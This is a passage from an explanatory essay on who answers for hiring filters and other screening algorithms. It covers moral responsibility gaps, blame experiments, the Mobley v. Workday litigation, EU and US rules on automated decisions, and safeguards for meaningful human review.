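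An employer can't excuse itself with ignorance it created. Hart's captain may have been too drunk to steer when his ship hit the rocks, but we can trace his responsibility back to his earlier decision to drink. Similarly, an employer that never tested its software or kept records may be unable to explain why the software rejected applicant 412, but it is responsible for the decisions that left it unable to answer. Ignorance is no defence if the company set the rule itself, as the EEOC alleged iTutorGroup did with its age limits.

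### Harms that nobody seems to answer for

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) explains his argument. On his account, the people who make and use such machines can neither fully control nor predict what the machines will do, so they fail both of the traditional conditions for moral responsibility, and the machine is not a suitable target of blame.

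His argument is most convincing for a filter that has learned its criteria from data. Suppose a model trained on past hires rejected applicant 412 because it gives low scores to people with unusual job titles. No programmer wrote that rule, the head of recruitment did not know about it, and the vendor could not have predicted its effect on this vacancy.

But an employer can foresee that a filter will make mistakes without being able to predict each one. The "la Caixa" Foundation did not know which good proposals its models would reject in 2023, but it knew from its own test that they could reject a proposal that would have won a grant. People who use a filter knowing this are responsible for accepting the risk. If they tested it carefully and had good reason to accept the risk, they may not deserve blame, but they can still explain why they accepted it. A careful human reader might also have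 rejected applicant 412, and few people would call that a responsibility gap.

Another proposal is for somebody to accept responsibility in advance. Lima and colleagues cite the suggestion, originally about automated warfare, that a person of high enough standing could do this. They also note that some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for accidents. An executive who did the same for a hiring filter would give applicants somebody to complain to, but this promise can't make the executive blameworthy for a mistake that nobody could have foreseen.

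Sceptics doubt that the gap exists or that it matters. Some, cited by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, argue that moral practices are flexible enough to adapt to new technology. Peter Königs has questioned why a gap would be so bad, and John Danaher has argued that gaps can sometimes be welcome because they spare people the burden of tragic choices. Danaher's argument hardly fits hiring, because rejecting a job applicant is rarely a tragic choice and the applicant gains nothing if nobody has to explain the rejection.

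Responsibility can also be hard to locate because so many people share it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The vendor can say that the employer chose the cut-off, the employer can say that the vendor designed the scoring, and the manager can say that both happened earlier. Each statement may be true, but it shows only that the party making it did not do everything. Each party can still explain their own part. Loi and Spielkamp point out that organisations often make these explanations difficult to get by letting people demand them from the employee who used the software, but not from the employee's boss or the developer.

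In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that people have meaningful control over an automated system if it meets two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and their own responsibility for it. A filter that rejects people for unusual job titles fails the tracking condition if the employer sees nothing wrong with such titles. It also fails the tracing condition if nobody at the employer or the vendor understands it well enough to answer for it.

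On this view, putting a person at the end of the process is not enough for control, and control may be possible without one. It is difficult to decide whose reasons count. A filter could perfectly track an employer's wish to avoid older applicants. This kind of control therefore makes the employer responsible for the result, but it does not make the result fair.

### Scapegoats and laundered decisions

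Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise such systems may become "totemic humans" whose main function is to take the blame, although they only partly control the system.

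An employee who has to confirm hundreds of automated rejections in an afternoon is in this position. But some reviewers have more control. Either of the Foundation's two experts could save a proposal by expressing a reasonable doubt, so an expert who confirmed a rejection without reading the file could not fairly claim to be a scapegoat. A reviewer is a scapegoat only if they lacked the time, information or authority to do better.

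Organisations can avoid responsibility as well as misplace it. Rubel, Castro and Pham use the term "agency laundering" for cases that meet five conditions:

1. A person or organisation is morally responsible for some area, such as hiring.
2. It makes sure that something or somebody else plays a causal part in that area.
3. It presents that other party as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
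4. This hides how much the person or organisation itself contributed.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happened.

In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing its teachers' anger. The head appoints a committee of people known to oppose the subject, and later tells the teachers that the committee decided. Another head might also expect a committee to abolish the subject, but appoint one out of a sincere commitment to democratic decisions. Only the first head is laundering, because that head uses the appointment to conceal the real reasons for the result.

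An employer that wants younger staff could do the same by buying software that favours recent graduates and telling older applicants that they ranked low in an objective assessment. Laundering can also happen without such a plan. Rubel, Castro and Pham apply the term to Facebook, whose automated system offered advertisers antisemitic categories of users in 2017. They accept that the company had not intended this, but argue that it let the algorithm distract from the question of why it had built a system with so little supervision.

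Rubel, Castro and Pham say that the idea doesn't cover every use of software or every attempt to blame a computer, which would make it too broad. An organisation can delegate a decision and still explain itself. The NeurIPS chairs, for example, let a detector reject papers but published their thresholds and the reasons for them.

An employer can also launder its decisions through the manager, because the second condition can involve a person as well as a machine. When the employer tells applicant 412 that "a human makes every hiring decision", it draws attention to a manager who never saw the application and away from the people who chose the filter, which makes the manager a crumple zone too.

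### How people assign blame in experiments

Experiments can test whether delegating a decision helps people avoid blame, but they can't establish who deserves it. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), groups of four divided 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The first player could give everyone five points, or keep nine, give nine to the second player and give one to each of the other two. In some versions, the first player could leave the choice to the second player or to a computerised die. One of the other two could then give up a point to take up to seven from the rest of the group. The table shows how many points players lost on average after an unfair split.

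| Who made the unfair choice | First player lost | Second player lost |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person shifted most of the punishment away from the first player, while delegating to a die shifted less. First players who used the die still lost fewer points than the 4.64 lost by players in the same version who chose the unfair split themselves. Players also seemed to expect delegation to reduce their punishment, since 56 per cent delegated to the second player when somebody could punish them and only 17 per cent did when nobody could.

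*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested delegation to an algorithm, which is closer to a hiring filter than a person or a die is. In the study, 149 people solved puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for some and an equally accurate algorithm for others. The affected participants could add or deduct up to €4.

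Even after a failure, participants added money on average. In the algorithm group, they gave €0.85 to people who had relied on their own answers and €1.30 to those who had delegated. In the human group, the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people escape punishment. But the difference in the algorithm group was only just statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether delegating to an algorithm had a larger effect than delegating to a person.

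Advice may affect blame differently from delegation. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged people who had followed selfish advice. They assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one (37.79 against 35.74 on the study's scale), but they did not punish people who had followed human advice any less than those who had followed AI advice.

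People who work alongside an AI may even attract more blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants, who imagined that a two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Participants rated a human team member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that team member themselves. They saw the AI as less autonomous, and so as less able to have acted differently. The researchers had not registered their analyses in advance, and the participants only imagined the situation, but the pattern is what Elish's idea would predict.

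These results suggest that people may be lenient towards somebody who hands a whole task to a machine and harsh towards somebody who shares it with one. If that is true of hiring, an employer that uses a hard filter might be blamed less than a reviewer who tries to check the filter's results. That would be a bad incentive, but none of these experiments compared the two cases.

People also blame the AI itself. In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second chose to do it by hacking banks. Participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking, whether it was the human or the AI. They might likewise blame the filter that rejected applicant 412 more than the person who set its goal.

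If an AI can't bear blame, the blame people assign to it has to go elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, and 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27 to 73 per cent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user. None of the cases involved hiring, where the victim would be the applicant. But Lima and colleagues warn that explaining an algorithm's decisions can make the people affected seem to have had more control than they did. Somebody who hears that applicant 412 lacked a certain certificate may blame the applicant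 for not getting one and overlook the employer's decision to require it.

The word "responsible" also covers several judgements that people make separately. In two surveys of about 200 people each, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha asked participants to rate the responsibility of human judges and AI programs that advised on bail or decided it. Participants blamed humans and AI to a similar degree, but they considered humans more responsible for carrying out and overseeing the task. The surveys covered eight kinds of responsibility, and participants agreed most strongly that both humans and AI should justify their decisions. Even if an AI system can produce an explanation, only people can explain why an organisation chose to rely on the system.

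### Is a candidate owed a human decision?

Susienka argues that leaving a decision to an algorithm can be wrong even if the algorithm makes no mistake. When a decision will change someone's life, she holds, respect requires that a person who understands what it means for that individual make the decision and stand behind it, which she calls bearing the moral weight. An AI system can reach the same conclusion as an expert, but it cannot recognise the other person as an equal or share their vulnerability. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, a right that the legal scholars John Tasioulas and Aziz Huq have also discussed.

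Her main examples are judges and doctors, who already have duties to a particular defendant or patient. An employer has no such relationship with most of its 1,000 applicants, although it does with an employee seeking promotion or facing dismissal. Losing one chance of an interview is also less serious than a prison sentence, but failing the same filter at every employer could keep someone out of work for a long time. The argument is therefore stronger for some employment decisions than for others.

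One objection is that a more accurate filter may serve candidates better. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 applicants deserve an interview. If a tired reader would pick out 12 of them and the filter 16, insisting on the reader would mean that four fewer deserving people get an interview. This accuracy is hard to measure, but in the Monash experiment the AI scores were better than the recruiters' scores at predicting who would find work. Some people would also choose the machine. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) found in a laboratory experiment that more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about redistribution.

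Susienka could reply that accuracy and respect are different. She objects to statistical judgements because they treat people as members of a category rather than as individuals. But a recruiter who spends a minute on each application also relies on categories, such as the name of a university or a gap between jobs. Such a quick look probably does not give an applicant the recognition Susienka has in mind. She has similar doubts about reviewers who merely approve an algorithm's output, since they are under pressure to agree with it.

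The objection also concerns applicants as a group. A filter that helps more people overall can still reject some whom a human reader would have passed, perhaps including applicant 412. The four extra interviews for other people are a good reason for the employer to use the filter, but applicant 412 cannot learn from them why the filter rejected this application or whether anybody at the company would defend that reason.

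## Who is legally answerable for the result?

In the United States, applicant 412's main legal protection is discrimination law, which forbids employers from disadvantaging people because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. European data protection law limits the decisions that software may make alone. Neither gives applicants a general right to a good decision. If the filter rejected applicant 412 for having an unusual job title, and such titles are equally common in every protected group, US discrimination law probably offers no remedy.

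### Can a vendor be the employer's agent?

The leading case on screening software is Mobley v. Workday. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, and the plaintiffs doubt that a person had reviewed those applications, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters reporting.

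Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, so he had to show that laws written mainly for employers also apply to a vendor. The law firm Proskauer reports that the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that Workday was an "employment agency". In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that nothing supported the claim that Workday recruited candidates, but that its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

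On this theory, a vendor's liability depends on how much its software adds to the employer's criteria. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable. Lin found that Mobley had instead described software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. According to Epstein Becker Green, the court asked before ruling whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The employers might not know what the tool was doing, so a law that covered only them could leave the vendor free to sell it.

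Seyfarth, another law firm, doubts that most employers would describe themselves as delegating rejections to software. The July 2024 ruling didn't settle that, because a court at that stage assumes the plaintiff's facts are true. Lin decided only that Workday could be liable if Mobley proves those facts.

### The age claim

Mobley's case rests on disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. He has to prove a significant disparity, identify a specific practice and show that the practice caused the disparity. Lin rejected his separate claim that Workday meant to discriminate.

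In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age discrimination, which lets people with similar claims opt in to one lawsuit. Her order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Derek Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". To belong, an applicant must meet three conditions:

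1. Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
2. The result was not a recommendation to hire.
3. Either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the application automatically.

The definition therefore covers more than hard filters. One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone, and that its system cannot reject people without some involvement from the employer. Lin answered that software can participate in a decision without making it alone, so an applicant with a "low" match could count as having been denied a recommendation. She told the parties to work out which applicants should count as denied.

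The order would help applicant 412 because it lets people join the collective, and ask the court to stop the practice, without proving that they would have got the job or even that they were qualified for it. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms. Their qualifications may still affect whether they receive compensation. A stricter rule would defeat most claims against hard filters, since nobody can easily prove what a manager would have thought of a file the manager never opened.

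Workday objected that its customers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Just over 15,000 people eventually joined.

### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers this unsurprising because courts had accepted such claims for years. Workday wanted an appeals court to review the point immediately, but in July Lin refused to allow it (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

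The ruling of 22 June 2026 matters more for vendors. Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed, even for applicants who live outside the state, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that she also rejected the argument that Workday's liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, a company acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own actions. A vendor could therefore be liable even if no court ever examines the employers who used its tool.

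In the same ruling, Lin let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed two claims that the plaintiffs had added without the court's permission. One alleged discrimination against Asian Americans, and the other treated Workday as an employer because it screens its own applicants with the tools.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge refused in May to make Workday give the plaintiffs its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protects it. Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot use the withheld data to check that claim.

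### Who made the decisions?

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin not to let the case proceed as a class action and to break up the age collective, whose members would then have to sue individually. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of the filings, quotes the company describing itself as a vendor "that made none of the decisions they challenge".

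Workday says that each customer chooses whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. If so, whether Workday acted as an employer's agent would depend on the facts of each job. Workday also says that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the case, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data Workday had to disclose do not include it.

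Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features do no harm, because most applications fail whatever software the employer uses. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications. The comparison does suggest that applicants can't tell from a rejection whether an algorithm scored them.

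The plaintiffs argue that employers handed Workday part of the decision. Their complaint cites Workday's website, which advertised that its software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". They also argue that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing staff, so it learns to prefer similar people and repeats past biases. The complaint links the tools to pymetrics, the company whose games Bommasani and colleagues studied. Workday disputes the claim about training and says the feature in question only connects employers to other companies' AI.

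Workday is right that a person at the employer chooses whom to hire, but the plaintiffs' complaint concerns applicants removed before that choice. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Workday's tools removed applicants in this way at particular employers. Lin will hear both of Workday's arguments against group claims on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins those arguments, its liability will remain undecided, but few people could afford to sue alone.

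A ruling against Workday would not excuse the employers. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who says the EEOC has made clear that employers are liable for their vendors' mistakes. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 explicitly bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Individual hiring managers face less legal risk, because US courts have mostly refused to hold them personally liable under the federal laws in Mobley's case.

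### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

The Court of Justice of the EU extended this protection in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it disclosed only the general method and said that it merely supplied information and its customers made the decisions, much as Workday now argues.

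The Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time an applicant had a poor score. The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection, in which a bank might be unable to explain a score it had not calculated, while the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

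Under this test, an employer that rejects everyone outside the top 20 of the 1,000 applicants because of their scores has made 980 automated decisions. Under SCHUFA, a vendor that produced the scores may also have made those decisions. However, many vendors process applications only on the employer's instructions, and then the legal duties probably stay with the employer. The choice of applicant 73 from the shortlist is a human decision as long as the manager considers the files and doesn't simply pick the highest score.

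A ranking is harder to classify. Suppose the employer removes nobody, but the manager reads only the first 30 files. Applicant 412's file stays closed because of the algorithm's ranking, although the manager could have opened it. SCHUFA does not settle whether a manager who reads only the top of a ranking "draws strongly" on it.

Article 22 makes exceptions that let an employer automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the employer relies on contract or consent, applicants can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 give the example of a business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to remove irrelevant ones and produce a shortlist. An employer with 1,000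 applications has a weaker case that automation is necessary, since one person could skim them in a few days.

The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would undermine that argument. It would let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees' interests in Brussels, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The next step is talks with the other EU institutions, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. For now, the existing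 Article 22 applies.

### Recruitment software under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, its rules apply even when a person makes the final decision.

Article 14 requires the makers of such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell applicants that the system is in use.

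For applicant 412, the requirement that overseers be able to reverse the output matters more than awareness of automation bias, because nobody can sensibly reverse a rejection without access to the application. A regulator could read Article 14 as requiring systems to keep rejected files available to overseers. But the article sets no minimum number of files that anyone must read, so an overseer could comply without opening any.

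These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them for recruitment software to 2 December 2027. The Council gave the amendment final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect in July. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. That right depends on the system's high-risk classification, so it is probably postponed too.

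### How much human involvement is enough?

Other rules draw the line between automated and human decisions in different places. Under New York City's Local Law 144, the distinction depends on how much weight the employer gives the software. Under California's privacy rules, which will apply to automated hiring decisions from 1 January 2027, it depends on what the human reviewer knows and can do. UK law has required "meaningful human involvement" since February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22.

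| Rule | What counts as automated | What applicant 412 gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Software decides alone, or somebody draws strongly on its score | A ban on the decision unless an exception applies |
| UK | No human has meaningful involvement | Information about the decision, and a right to contest it and get human intervention |
| California privacy rules | No reviewer understands the output, analyses it with other relevant information and has authority to change the result | Notice, some access to information and, in certain cases, a right to opt out |
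| New York City | The score decides alone, outweighs every other factor or overrules a human conclusion | Advance notice and a published bias audit |

If a filter removes 980 people on its score alone, their rejections count as automated under all of these rules, though the manager's careful choice among the other 20 generally does not. An employer therefore can't rely on that final choice to make the whole process human. In data protection law, the relevant decision is the one about the person concerned, which for applicant 412 was the rejection.

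The rules give different results when a reviewer must confirm the rejections. If the reviewer clicks through 980 flagged files in an afternoon, the California rules do not count this as human involvement, because the reviewer has analysed nothing beyond the flag. The UK regulator takes a similar view of rubber-stamped rejections. New York City's law covers the process if the score outweighs every other factor, but employers largely decide for themselves whether it does. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city had found one among the same companies.

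A reviewer who reads every file is harder to assess, because they may satisfy all of these tests and still follow the algorithm's mistakes, as many recruiters did in experiments.

The remedies differ more than the definitions do. In the UK, an employer can now automate most hiring decisions without fitting one of the old exceptions, provided it offers the safeguards. Restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Applicant 412 can ask for a human to reconsider the case, but only applicants who ask get this real chance of having the rejection overturned. If 5 per cent of the 980 rejected applicants asked, the employer would have to review 49 applications, and the other 931 would stay rejected without anyone looking at them.

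California employers do not have to offer the right to opt out if applicants can appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision. They also do not have to offer it for software that only assesses whether someone can do the job, as long as the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. California's separate employment discrimination rules, in force since October 2025, apply even when software merely facilitates a human decision, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years.

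New York City's law helps applicants as a group but does little for any individual applicant. It does not entitle applicant 412 to human review. The required audit compares pass rates by sex and by race or ethnicity but not by age, so a tool could pass it and still produce the age disparity that the 15,000 people in Mobley's collective allege.

### Contest entrants and authors

If a filter removes someone's story or paper, they have much less protection than a job applicant. Employment law doesn't cover them unless the prize is in effect a job. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and admission to education, but not literary prizes, conference papers or research grants.

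Data protection law may still apply. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data, and the same reasoning could cover a named author's entry and its score. The decision must also affect the author in a way comparable to a legal effect, which is harder to establish. Missing a story prize would rarely meet that condition, but losing a grant that pays for years of research might.

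The "la Caixa" Foundation's filter is a borderline case. Rejected researchers can lose a large grant and a place in the next call, so the effect may well be significant. But the experts who check the flags let more than a third of the flagged proposals through in 2025, whereas the banks in SCHUFA refused almost everyone with a poor score. This suggests that the experts do not simply follow the algorithm. If a court still found their checks too superficial to count, the Foundation would need one of the exceptions in Article 22, and its refusal to hear appeals would be hard to defend.

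Entrants can also rely on what the organiser promised. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize states that people read the entries at every stage. If an organiser made that promise and then secretly used a hard filter, entrants might have a claim for breach of contract or misleading conduct, though their losses would usually be small. An organiser can avoid this problem by announcing the filter in its rules. The NeurIPS position paper track published its ban on AI-written papers, and authors who submitted had accepted the track's rules.

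Public funders have further duties, because courts can review whether a public body followed a fair and lawful procedure, though they rarely review whether a proposal was good. An author rejected by a private contest or conference can usually do little more than write to the organisers and submit the work elsewhere.

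## Which safeguards give the human a real say?

An employer that wants its managers to have a real say in hiring can change how the filter selects applicants, have people check the rejections, change how it presents the shortlist to managers, or review decisions afterwards. Applicants whose files the manager never sees depend mostly on changes to the filter and checks of the rejections.

### Before the cut

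The head of recruitment set the shortlist at 20 without knowing how many good candidates it would contain. *Improving Screening Processes via Calibrated Subset Selection* (Wang, Joachims and Gomez Rodriguez, 2022) proposes a way to choose the cut-off score so that shortlists contain, on average, at least a set number of good candidates.

Suppose that staff have fully reviewed 10,000 past applicants, whatever their scores, and recorded who deserved an interview. The employer wants shortlists from pools of 1,000 to include at least five such people on average, or 0.5 per cent of the pool. It lowers the cut-off until the past applicants who were both good and above it make up 0.5 per cent of the 10,000, plus a safety margin of

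√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

where n is the number of past applicants and α is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 past applicants and a 10 per cent risk, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. To guarantee five good candidates, the employer therefore has to aim for about 17. With only 1,000 past applicants, it would have to aim for about 44. If only 30 people in a typical pool are good, no cut-off can meet that target, and the method offers no guarantee.

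The guarantee holds on average across vacancies, but not for each one. Suppose some applicants are certain to be good, others have a 0.5 per cent chance, and the scores cannot distinguish the two kinds. To expect five good applicants, an employer would have to shortlist five people from a pool of the first kind but all 1,000 from a pool of the second, yet the filter has to treat both pools alike. Wang and colleagues proved that scores can be right on average and still produce badly wrong shortlists for particular pools.

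In simulations with US census data, where being employed stood in for being qualified, the method met its target of five qualified people from pools of 100, while three methods without such a guarantee fell short. When the scores became less accurate, the method made the shortlist longer, which would give the employer more to read.

The past reviews would also take a lot of time, more than 800 hours for 10,000 files at five minutes each. The guarantee depends on future applicants resembling past ones, and any bias in the judgements of who was good carries over into it.

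A longer list still follows the algorithm's order. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a filter that deliberately advances some people whose chances are uncertain. Suppose an algorithm gives one applicant a 10 per cent chance of being hired if interviewed, give or take 2 points. It gives applicant 412 an 8 per cent chance, give or take 6 points, with the wider range because it has data on few people with similar job titles. A standard filter ranks the first applicant higher. An exploring filter compares the tops of the two ranges, 12 and 14 per cent, and ranks applicant 412 higher. The algorithm can then use information from the interview to judge similar people.

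Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter using a large US company's records of applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

| Who chose the interviewees | Share hired after interview | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

For every 100 interviews, the exploring algorithm produced about five fewer hires than the standard algorithm, but still far more than the recruiters did. It also selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did when it had no information about race, ethnicity or gender.

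These are estimates. The company knew the outcomes only for people its recruiters had interviewed, so the researchers inferred the rest from similar applicants. They also found that people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than people chosen by lenient ones, which suggests the recruiters were not spotting merit that wasn't in the data. However, being hired reflects the company's preferences as well as an applicant's ability, and the company did not use either filter in practice.

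Uncertainty can also guide who gets a more expensive assessment. In *Making the Cut*, Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2019) designed algorithms that divide a budget among résumé screening, phone interviews and visits. In simulations with data from a large US graduate programme in computer science, these algorithms made better choices or spent less than the existing process.

### Checking the rejections

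An employer can estimate how many good candidates its filter loses by having people read a random sample of the rejected files. Suppose they read 100 of the 980 and find nobody who deserved an interview. If 3 per cent of the rejected applicants were good, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The employer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 per cent, so the filter could still have lost about 29 good candidates.

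Combining samples from several vacancies gives a better estimate. If ten such samples contain no good candidate, the upper limit falls to about 0.3 per cent, or three people per vacancy, as long as the filter and the applicants stay much the same.

These limits hold only if the readers recognise every good candidate. If they recognise only six in ten, the limit after one sample rises from 29 people to about 49. Readers might judge more fairly if the employer mixed in some shortlisted files and hid the algorithm's verdicts, since the "la Caixa" experts said they could not approach a proposal neutrally once they knew it had been flagged.

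Reading a sample of 100 rejections takes more than eight hours at five minutes a file. Applicant 412 has only about a one in ten chance of being in that sample, so the review mainly helps later applicants, and only if the employer corrects the filter.

If people review every rejection, the employer has to decide how many of them must agree to a rescue. Suppose that 10 of the 980 rejections are wrong, and that reviewers override right and wrong advice as often as the recruiters studied by Cecil and colleagues. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, the results are roughly these:

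| Who can rescue an applicant | Good candidates rescued (of 10) | Unsuitable applicants returned (of 970) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 6 | 280 |
| Either of two reviewers | 8 | 475 |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 3 | 80 |

Letting either reviewer reinstate a rejected applicant recovers the most good candidates, but here it also puts nearly half of the rejected pool back under consideration. This rule works better for a small batch of doubtful cases, such as the 98 proposals that the Foundation's experts checked in 2023.

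The two reviewers also need to work separately. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) cites a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Two colleagues looking at the same screen may each assume the other has checked.

### When the manager chooses

People anchor on recommendations, so an employer can ask managers to record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of forcing people to reflect: a 30-second wait before the advice appeared, and a button people had to press to see it.

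The task involved meals rather than job applicants, contest entries or papers. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. The table shows how well participants identified it.

| | No AI | AI advice shown at once, with an explanation | AI advice with forced reflection |
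|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Were right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Were right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forced reflection helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but they still did worse on the questions it got wrong than people without AI. It did not clearly improve overall accuracy, which implies that people also rejected more of the AI's right answers. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. People found the versions of the system that forced reflection more complex. The three methods of forcing reflection did not clearly differ, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

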